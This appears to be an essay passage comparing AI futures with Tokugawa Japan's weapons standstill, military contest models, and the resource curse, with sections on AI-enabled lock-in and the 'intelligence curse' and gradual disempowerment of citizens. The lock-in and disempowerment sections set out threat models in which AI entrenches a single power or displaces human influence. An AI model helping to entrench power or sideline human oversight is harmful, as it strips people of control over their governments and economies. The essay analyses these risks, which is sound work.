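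Japanese officials knew that Britain had defeated China in 1842, and in the same year the scholar Sakuma Shōzan judged Edo's coastal defences to be poor. But the shogunate was short of money, and letting the lords rearm against foreigners would also have made them more dangerous to the shogunate. After 1853 it had to take that risk. Two of the domains that bought Western weapons, Satsuma and Chōshū, led the overthrow of the shogunate in 1868.

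Japan then caught up quickly. In 1904 and 1905, about fifty years after Perry's visit, it destroyed most of Russia's fleet with warships built mainly in Britain. Japan could reverse its long standstill because other countries had kept improving their weapons and were willing to sell them.

### Economic growth without rivals

Japan's economy advanced more than its weapons did. *Japan and the Great Divergence, 730-1874* (Bassino, Broadberry and colleagues, 2018) estimates output from records of farmland, harvests, wages and population. Between 1600 and 1721 the population rose from 17 million to 31 million, while output per person hardly changed. After 1721 population growth slowed and output per person began to rise.

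Farm output per person followed the same pattern, falling from about 1.5 koku in 1600 to 1.3 in 1721, then rising to nearly 1.8 in 1846. One koku is roughly enough rice to feed a person for a year. The rise after 1721 was about a third in 125 years, or 0.23 per cent a year. Rural industry, such as spinning and weaving in villages, grew faster. Figures for 1874 are higher again, but they include the effects of reopening trade, so they are a poor guide to what Japan achieved in isolation.

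Britain grew much faster than Japan. Japanese output per person was about 60 per cent of the British level in 1600 and about a quarter by the 1870s. The estimates for this period could be wrong by around 10 per cent, which is far too little to explain the change.

Comparison with the rest of Asia suggests that the lack of military rivals did not cause Japan's technical standstill. India had almost constant warfare in the eighteenth century, but its output per person declined after about 1600, while output per person in peaceful Japan rose slowly. War was clearly not enough to make a country rich. Japan's isolation may have done more harm than peace, since it kept out foreign machines and ideas as well as foreign armies.

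### Why near-equal rivals race hardest

Military competition does not always improve weapons. Indian rulers quickly adopted the latest guns, but most of the improvements came from Europe. China was at war with foreign enemies for 56 per cent of the years from 1500 to 1799, but for only 3 per cent excluding wars against nomads. Early guns were not much use against nomads because they were too mobile. *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* (Hoffman 2012) explains such differences with a model of a contest between two rulers.

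The rulers compete for a prize worth P, which might be territory, trade or glory. Each first decides whether to take part, which means paying a fixed cost b for an army and a tax system. Each then chooses an amount of effort, z₁ or z₂, at a cost of c₁ or c₂ per unit. These unit costs are largely political, because a ruler whose subjects resist taxes finds it harder to pay for a war. A ruler's chance of winning is that ruler's share of the total effort, so the first ruler can expect

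P × z₁ / (z₁ + z₂) − c₁z₁ − b.

Each ruler adds effort until one more unit would cost as much as it is expected to bring in. For the first ruler this happens when Pz₂ / (z₁ + z₂)² = c₁, and for the second when Pz₁ / (z₁ + z₂)² = c₂. Adding the two equations gives the total effort:

z₁ + z₂ = P / (c₁ + c₂).

This is the same kind of contest in which two AI companies would each spend $25 billion to win a $100 billion market, except that the rulers' costs may differ. With P = 100, the results are as follows, before subtracting the fixed cost:

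| Unit costs | Total effort | First ruler's gain | Second ruler's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 and 3 | 25 | 56.25 | 6.25 |
| 1 and 9 | 10 | 81 | 1 |
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 25 | 25 |

When the costs are 1 and 9, the weaker ruler wins a tenth of the time and spends nearly all of the expected winnings on effort, leaving only 1. If competing also has a fixed cost above 1, the weaker ruler does better to withdraw. The stronger ruler then takes the prize unopposed and has no reason to make any effort.

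Hoffman assumes that rulers improved their weapons mainly by using them, so each unit of effort gave them another chance to find an improvement. If that chance were 2 per cent per unit, 50 units would have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one improvement, and 10 units would have an 18 per cent chance. Without any effort, there would be no improvement.

For a given leader, the race is most intense when the rival is nearly as strong. But equality alone does not produce much effort. Two rulers with costs of 5 make no more total effort than two with costs of 1 and 9, although the equal pair is much less likely to withdraw.

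Tokugawa Japan fits the case of a ruler without an opponent. Ieyasu's family had no equal at home, and fighting abroad would have required an expensive navy. Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who ruled before Ieyasu, had invaded Korea twice in the 1590s and failed partly because he lacked such a navy. The model explains less well why the shogunate worked so hard to keep its lords weak, since in the model a ruler who has already won can stop.

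If the model applies to AI, the United States and China race hard because they are closely matched. Chip controls raise China's costs. If the controls doubled those costs from 1 to 2, China's effort would fall from 25 to 11 and America's from 25 to 22, so both would slow down. The slowdown would not last if China learned to make good chips cheaply.

Judging by the model, a country far enough behind would give up, but fear could keep it in the race. Hoffman notes that a loss suffered by a ruler who stays out and fails to defend the realm has the same effect as a lower fixed cost. Suppose the fixed cost is 3 and the weaker ruler would gain 1 before subtracting it. The ruler would lose 2 by taking part, which is worse than staying out at no loss but better than staying out and losing 5 to an invader. A government that expects a dominant AI power to exploit it may therefore keep racing with little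 hope of winning, or attack instead, an option the model does not include.

AI would not stop improving just because states stopped competing. Research became a more important source of new weapons in the nineteenth century, and The Montreal Review's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* notes that it kept military innovation going even when there was less fighting. AI companies also have paying customers who want better models whether or not states are rivals. AI would come to a standstill only if someone restricted the companies too, as the shogunate restricted its gunsmiths.

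### One power or one permanent agreement

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world order with a single highest decision-making agency. The agency could be a dictatorship, a democratic world government, or a set of global rules with effective enforcement. A state might create a singleton by gaining a decisive strategic advantage, or several might create one by treaty.

According to *What is lock-in?*, the physicist Jess Riedel argues that if AI ran such an order and its values never changed, those values would be locked in. Writers on AI often use "lock-in" in this sense, which is closer to entrenchment and much stronger than saying that something is hard to leave.

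Past rulers could not achieve this because they died, their successors had other ideas, officials disobeyed and foreigners interfered. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI as capable as people could remove these obstacles. An institution could store digital copies of its rules in many places and repair any copy that differed from the rest. If nobody knew how an old rule applied to a new situation, the institution could restart an early version of its AI and ask. Reliable AI systems could replace officials who might disobey. If most of the world's powers supported the institution at the start, no outsider would be strong enough to overthrow it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it could last for millions of years.

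A small yearly risk of collapse adds up over centuries. A government with a 1 per cent chance of falling each year has about an 8 per cent chance of lasting 250 years, roughly as long as the Tokugawa did. If AI reduced the yearly risk to 0.01 per cent, the government would have about a 90 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years.

The shogunate controlled guns less tightly than AI inspectors could control data centres. It had to repeat its orders about gun licences, lords enforced them only as far as it suited them, and village smiths made guns without permission. AI inspectors could watch every data centre continuously and would not take bribes or get bored. Outsiders such as Perry also exposed Japan's weaknesses and eventually forced it to change, and foreign shipyards and other suppliers helped it recover by selling it what it had missed. A worldwide order would have no outsiders to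 pressure or help it.

Such an order could begin with good intentions. Suppose all major powers agree to limit AI because nobody can yet control superintelligence, and they give AI inspectors the power to shut down any data centre that exceeds the limit. Forty years later, researchers may have found a safe way to build better medical AI. But if changing the limit requires every government's consent, one ruler who fears a better-informed population could block the change. The inspectors would keep enforcing the old limit, and anyone who built a data centre to show that it was no longer needed would be breaking the agreement.

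*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that governments may have to make decisions of this kind very quickly. If AI compressed a century of technical progress into ten years, governments would no longer have a generation to learn from their mistakes. Some solutions, such as agreements to share power, may be possible only before AI changes who holds it.

All this shows that permanent entrenchment might be technically possible, not that it is likely. It depends on AI that follows its instructions reliably for a very long time, and today's methods for ensuring that are imperfect. The Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”* lists lock-in among the weakest parts of the blog's case for the importance of this century, and calls the blog's main discussion of the idea "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-In* answers some of the technical doubts, but nobody can test a claim about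 millions of years. Even an order that lasted only as long as the Tokugawa would be bad for the people living under it.

### What peace is worth

Europe's rivalry produced better guns but also enormous suffering. Its main powers were at war 71 per cent of the time on average between 1550 and 1600, and still 29 per cent of the time between 1750 and 1800. The Thirty Years War alone killed several million people in central Europe. Europeans also used their weapons abroad, and by 1800 they had conquered about 35 per cent of the globe. Few Japanese villagers would have been better off if their country had improved its muskets but gone to war.

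The case for a peaceful AI order is stronger still, because a war between nuclear powers could kill more people in a day than the Thirty Years War did in three decades. The contest model also supports this case. In it, two equal rulers spend half the value of the prize trying to take it from each other, and that figure doesn't include the deaths.

Peace did not require economic stagnation in Japan, nor would it under an AI agreement that restricted only dangerous research. Farmers and rural manufacturers kept improving their methods under a government that had suppressed nearly all military competition. Merchants in Osaka were trading rice futures by 1730, well before most of Europe had anything similar. With AI, however, the same model may help a chemist design both a medicine and a weapon, so a rule against weapons research could easily restrict medical research too.

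*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and giving many parties access to the best AI. This would make it harder for one power to entrench itself. But if those parties were hostile to each other, they would become near-equal rivals, the kind that race hardest. The approach therefore works best among countries that already trust each other, and it needs an agreement with countries outside that group.

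### Agreements that can end

Governments can keep an agreement from becoming permanent by giving it an expiry date and reviewing it regularly. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a treaty to replace it. An expiry date may therefore fail to keep an agreement temporary, or may end a useful limit when relations are bad.

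The rule for what happens when governments disagree at a review can greatly affect whether an agreement survives. Suppose two governments each have an independent 70 per cent chance of wanting to continue. The agreement has a 49 per cent chance of surviving if both must renew it, and a 91 per cent chance if it continues unless both end it. Requiring both to renew protects better against entrenchment, while requiring both to end it protects better against a new race.

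As a compromise, the limits on AI could continue by default, but both governments would have to renew the inspectors' power to enforce them. A government that wanted changes could refuse to renew that power until the other agreed to negotiate, although each would have to trust the other not to start racing in the meantime.

Reviews would also have to be more frequent than in older treaties. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have met to review it every five years since 1975. If AI made technology advance ten times as fast, governments would need to review an AI treaty every six months to keep pace equally well. Few legislatures could ratify major changes that often. Governments could instead agree in advance on tests whose results would loosen or tighten the limits, and renegotiate fully only in unforeseen cases that the tests do not cover.

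## Oil states and governments that do not need their citizens

The Tokugawa shoguns had no serious rivals, but they depended largely on rice taxes from villagers, so they could not let farming collapse. A government that depends on an oil field needs only some engineers, some guards and a port to collect its revenue. Political scientists have long studied how this affects such governments' treatment of their people, and some writers on AI expect a government funded mainly by AI companies to behave similarly.

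### How oil money can do harm

The resource curse is the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly, and to have worse governments, than similar countries without such wealth. Part of the explanation is that oil exports can make a country's other exports unprofitable. Suppose a furniture maker spends 900 pesos on a chair and sells it abroad for $100. At 10 pesos to the dollar, it earns 1,000 pesos, a profit of 100. If oil exports bring in so many dollars that a dollar buys only 8 pesos, the same chair earns 800 pesos and loses 100. Factories close, and they may not reopen when the oil price falls. Economists call this Dutch disease, after the effect of natural gas exports on industry in the Netherlands.

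*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) reviews political explanations for why oil might hinder democracy. A government with enough oil revenue can keep taxes low, which may make people less inclined to demand a say in how it spends the money. It can also buy support, as Mexico's ruling party did during the oil boom of the 1970s, or pay for repression. In the 1990s, the Republic of Congo used oil revenue to build up its army and train a presidential guard. Oil can also make a country rich without giving many people the education and specialised jobs that have helped citizens elsewhere to organise.

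Oil wealth does not guarantee that a ruler will stay in power. The shah of Iran spent much of his oil money on the military, but a revolution still overthrew him in 1979.

### Norway, Venezuela and two autocracies

According to Ross, fuel exports in 1995 were worth 13.5 per cent of Norway's output and 18.8 per cent of Venezuela's. Norway put much of its oil income into a fund that invests abroad and held over $1.7 trillion by 2025, more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. Venezuela's economy shrank by roughly three quarters between 2013 and 2021, and nearly 8 million people have left the country. The 2014 fall in oil prices, price controls, the decline of the state oil company and American sanctions all contributed, so oil dependence explains only part of the collapse.

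The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden points out that Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, with working courts, an honest civil service and a critical press. Venezuela was also a democracy from 1958, and for decades its main parties kept support partly by sharing out oil money. When the money ran short in the 1980s and 1990s, voters abandoned those parties.

Autocracies also differ in how widely they share oil wealth. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received slightly more than $8,000 in resource income per person each year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that autocrats share oil wealth when they fear a revolt. Oman's sultan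 did not need his subjects' taxes, but he had fought a long rebellion in the south of the country and needed to avoid more unrest.

### Does oil keep autocrats in power?

Ross tested the political claim on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, scoring each government from 0 to 10 for democracy. Higher fuel exports predicted a lower score five years later, after allowing for income, religion, the earlier score, the year and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. An oil exporter like Kuwait, with fuel exports worth 46 per cent of output, would score about 1.6 points lower than a similar country without oil. By the same estimates, income would have to rise more than fivefold to make up the difference.

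But countries with oil may differ from others in ways that nobody measured. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing each country with itself over time. When Ross did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant, as he reported in a footnote.

In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made that kind of comparison their main test, with data going back to 1800, and found no resource curse. They also concluded that 45 of the 53 resource-reliant countries they looked at had either benefited politically or been unaffected.

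Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the analysis with the same data but allowed oil's effect to differ before and after about 1980. They found no strong evidence of a curse in the earlier period, but clear evidence that oil held democracy back in the later one. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic at more than twice the rate of those with it. They also objected to the count of 53 countries because it had no comparison group. Most oil states became somewhat more democratic, but other states moved much further.

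They attribute the break to governments in poorer countries nationalising their oil industries in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had taken most of the profit. Lall, who used statistical estimates to fill gaps in the data, also found the curse only after nationalisation. Economists still disagree about how well the result holds under other methods.

If oil money props up autocrats, losing it should weaken them. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries whose production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Much of the world was becoming more democratic too, but after 15 years the countries had gained about 9 points on a 100-point scale relative to the average trend among these oil producers. Government revenue fell and pro-democracy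 protests increased, as the theory predicts. Something else could have happened around the time of each peak, but this is less likely to explain the change because the peaks came in different years and democracy had shown no unusual trend beforehand.

Oil money probably helps autocrats stay in power once they control it. The evidence that it turns established democracies into dictatorships is much weaker. Who collects the profits from AI therefore matters. If private companies keep them, as they did with oil profits before the 1970s, governments will still need other taxpayers, though the companies may become very powerful.

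### Why some oil states start more conflicts

Oil money can also free a leader to take risks abroad. *Oil and Revolutionary Governments* (Colgan, 2010) examines military disputes between 1945 and 2001, including threats and shows of force as well as fighting. It defines a petrostate as a country whose net oil exports are worth at least a tenth of its economic output. Petrostates entered an average of 0.69 disputes a year, and other countries 0.44. The difference was greatest for disputes the petrostates started, so the usual explanation, that states fight to seize someone else's oil, cannot be the main one.

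Most of the aggression came from petrostates with revolutionary governments, which had overthrown their country's main institutions. They were more than three times as likely as other states to start a dispute, while oil without a revolution made little difference. Colgan argues that revolutions tend to bring risk-takers to power and remove the people who could restrain them. Oil then pays for weapons and for political support if a war goes badly. Saddam Hussein led Iraq into costly wars against Iran and Kuwait, gained almost nothing and stayed in power until a foreign army removed him in 2003. According to the Wilson Center's *Petro-Aggression*, Libya spent as much as 25 per cent of its revenue on the military in some years, and its leader, Muammar Qaddafi, stayed in power despite repeated clashes with Chad.

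In Fearon's example of two evenly matched states, each would accept as little as 30 per cent of the stakes rather than fight a war that cost it 20 per cent of them. If one leader can use oil money to avoid most of the personal cost, and so feels a loss of only 5 per cent, that leader will insist on at least 45 per cent. Peaceful deals are still possible, but there are fewer of them, and the other side is more likely to offer too little.

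In *Pax Petrolica?*, Jang and Smith (2021) think the data fit the idea that oil states are peaceful better than the idea that they are aggressive. According to Colgan's summary of their criticism in *Oil and War* (2021), the finding about revolutionary petrostates is no longer statistically significant once a model accounts separately for the Iran–Iraq War, which supplies only 18 observations, one for each country in each of nine years. Relying so heavily on one war seriously weakens a claim about petrostates in general. But the war killed hundreds of thousands of people, and oil revenue helped both governments keep fighting, so it remains good evidence of what can happen.

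*Oil prices and interstate conflict* (Hendrix, 2017) reports that petrostates get into more disputes when oil prices are high. This fits Colgan's account, because high prices give leaders more to spend. Under Saddam, Iraq's oil income supported both entrenched rule and war, and the result for Iraqis was economic ruin as well.

### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the resource curse to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays. They start from the reasons powerful organisations have to treat ordinary people well. Workers bring in taxes and profits, and citizens can vote out a government or rebel against it. A state that builds a good school can expect its pupils to pay more tax as adults. A technology company gives its engineers free meals because competitors want to hire them.

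If AI could do nearly every job more cheaply than a person, companies would stop hiring, and the government would collect less tax from wages and more from the companies that make or use AI. An extra year of schooling would no longer raise tax revenue. Parents might still want a human teacher for their children, but most would have no wages to pay one, and the government would gain nothing by paying. People without incomes would also find it harder to organise or make demands, so the government could ignore them more safely.

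Drago and Laine argue that companies could do without ordinary people as customers, because companies and governments could mostly buy from each other. An AI company might buy electricity from a power company, which buys robots from a factory, which buys AI. The owners would still want things, from military power to colonies on Mars, and their spending would direct what the economy produced.

They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and oil states still need people as soldiers and officials. AI could do much of that work too. An earlier essay behind the series, *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, argues that this would also entrench whoever already held power, because newcomers could no longer rise through their own work.

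### How rivalry punishes generosity

A government could tax AI companies and pay every citizen a basic income. Drago and Laine fear that this government would fall behind governments that spent the money on more AI. Suppose two states each have an AI income of 100, which would grow by 20 per cent a year if they reinvested all of it. One gives its citizens 5 per cent and reinvests the rest, so its income grows by 19 per cent a year and reaches 569 after ten years. The other gives its citizens 30 per cent, grows by 14 per cent a year and reaches 371. If the two are military rivals, that gap could be dangerous.

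A fixed payment to citizens, however, takes a smaller share of income as income grows. If the second state paid its citizens a fixed 30 a year instead of 30 per cent, it would reach 463, and its rival would be 23 per cent ahead instead of 53. Drago and Laine accept that abundance would reduce the pressure, but note that competition between states has no natural stopping point. A government that thinks a small lead could be decisive may resent even a small payment.

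Military competition has often given rulers reasons to invest in their people. *The Intelligence Curse*, by Drago and Laine, cites research on ancient weapons by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate a battlefield. Power and wealth became less concentrated after iron, which was more plentiful, made it possible to arm a large part of the population. Modern states that wanted big armies and productive factories had similar reasons to educate people and give them rights. If machines do the fighting and the work, military competition will no longer give rulers those reasons, and it may push them to spend less on their people.

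### What a government's budget does to bargaining power

Imagine a government that collects 100 a year, half of it from wages. After AI has replaced most labour, it still collects 100, but only a tenth comes from wages:

| Source of revenue | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages | 50 | 10 |
| Taxes on consumption | 30 | 15 |
| Taxes on AI companies and other capital | 20 | 75 |

A training programme costs 2 a year and raises wages by 5 per cent. Before the change it brings in 2.5 in extra wage taxes, more than it costs. Afterwards it brings in 0.5, so a government interested only in revenue would close it.

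Strikes lose their force in the same way. If a fifth of all workers stopped work for six months, the government would lose a tenth of the year's wage taxes, which is 5 before the change and 1 after it. The most it would pay to end the strike therefore falls by four fifths. But an AI company that paid 15 of the 75 could ask for concessions worth up to 15 by threatening to leave.

Citizens would still have the vote, and voters can have a lot of influence even if they don't earn wages. Most pensioners don't work, yet Social Security and Medicare, which mainly serve older people, account for more than a third of US federal spending, and politicians who threaten those programmes tend to lose votes. But pensioners paid into the system for decades, and most workers expect to be old one day. People who had never worked might have fewer allies among the owners of the machines.

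The link between taxes and representation is also weaker than it sounds. The political scientist John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes, found little evidence that taxation had led to demands for accountability in the Middle East. Heavy taxes there caused revolts but no pressure for democracy. If taxes did little to create accountability, losing them may do less damage than one would expect from their share of the budget. The danger is greatest where elections are already weak, because citizens there would lose their economic leverage and could not rely on their votes instead.

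### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that people influence the economy, culture and the state in two ways. They do so deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and also because these systems cannot work without them. A shop sells coffee that people like because its customers have wages to spend, and an official can refuse a cruel order. The paper argues that this second kind of influence disappears as AI takes over each task, even if every AI system does what its user asks and none tries to seize power.

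People would earn and spend a shrinking share of income. They might still live well for a time, but they would have less say in what the economy produced, and eventually they might be unable to compete with AI companies for land and energy. Governments would need fewer taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and could use AI to stop protests before they grew. AI systems would also write more of the news and entertainment and become companions to more people. Harmful ideologies that destroyed their followers have tended to die out because they needed living believers, but AI systems could spread such an ideology by themselves.

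Losses in one area could then cause losses in another. Suppose a company replaces most of its staff with AI and becomes very profitable. It can spend some of the profit on lobbying against an AI tax and some on advertising that makes opposition look old-fashioned. If the tax fails, the company has more to spend next time.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that if citizens rely on the state for their income, the state gains economic power over them while they lose their economic power over the state. A basic income would protect people from poverty but leave them dependent on the goodwill of whoever set the payment. Giving them shares that are hard to confiscate would be safer, though a determined government could still take them.

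In the intelligence curse, some people still give the orders and benefit from them. Kulveit and colleagues think that even the people at the top might lose control, because they would depend on AI advice too complicated to check. The history of oil states gives some support to their claims about the economy and the state. Their claims about culture are more speculative, because people have made nearly all the culture in every society so far.

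If AI systems reliably served their users, people could ask them to watch for this loss of influence and help resist it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that obedience is not enough, since a company's AI would obediently help the company replace its workers. But good AI advisers would also make citizens much harder to mislead. A lot depends on whether ordinary people get advice as good as governments and large companies get.

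### Where AI differs from oil

AI companies need skilled people to build their models, just as oil companies need skilled people. A few thousand engineers can bargain for excellent salaries without improving anybody else's position.

A more important difference is that oil states sell mostly to foreigners, so they can neglect their own people and still find buyers. AI companies sell largely to businesses that depend on ordinary consumers, whose spending makes up about 70 per cent of US output. Mass poverty would therefore hurt companies too, unless the economy changed so much that they mainly served one another. Even so, no single company would gain much by keeping its own workers to prevent that poverty.

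AI may also be less profitable than oil. Oil from the best fields sells for far more than it costs to produce because such fields are scarce. If many companies offer similar AI models, competition will push prices down towards cost, and most of the benefit will go to users. A government would then have no huge profit to fund itself with. The analogy works best if one or two companies keep a large lead.

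Even large AI profits could be hard to tax because a company, unlike an oil field, can shift its profits or build its next data centre abroad. Corporate taxes brought in only 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, according to *The Intelligence Curse*. Governments that failed to tax AI profits would become poorer if wages fell, but they would still need their citizens' taxes. This would be a different problem from the resource curse, but it might be just as bad for people who rely on public services.

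The last difference is institutions. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries which were already fairly democratic did not. Most rich democracies would enter an AI boom with institutions more like Norway's than Equatorial Guinea's. Drago and Laine are less hopeful about autocracies. They doubt that fear of revolt, which helped Omanis, would still restrain a ruler with AI surveillance and armed drones.

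### Are people losing their economic importance yet?

Data from 2025 showed effects on some young workers but no general loss of jobs. Using American payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford reported in August 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to other jobs since late 2022. Older workers in the same jobs had seen no such decline. In October the Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption in the American labour market as a whole. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect of chatbots on workers' pay or hours. These results are compatible, since companies can stop hiring beginners long before they dismiss anyone. The studies also covered a period when AI was much weaker than what companies had by the end of 2026.

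Labour's share of income is closer to what the two arguments are about. Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 60 per cent of US output for over a century. A narrower official measure, which covers businesses outside farming, fell from about 64 per cent around 2000 to about 54 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. Most of that fall came before 2015, too early for today's AI to have caused it. The fall shows that labour's share can drop by about ten percentage points without democracy ending, though workers still received more than half of the income.

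Drago and Laine suggest watching government revenue. Oil provides about 30 per cent of the Norwegian state's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's, and they would worry if AI companies began to provide similar shares elsewhere. By then it might be late to act. Workers who still pay half of all taxes can insist on a public fund, a share in AI profits or stronger courts, and a government would find it expensive to refuse them. Once they pay only a tenth, they will have to rely mainly on their votes.
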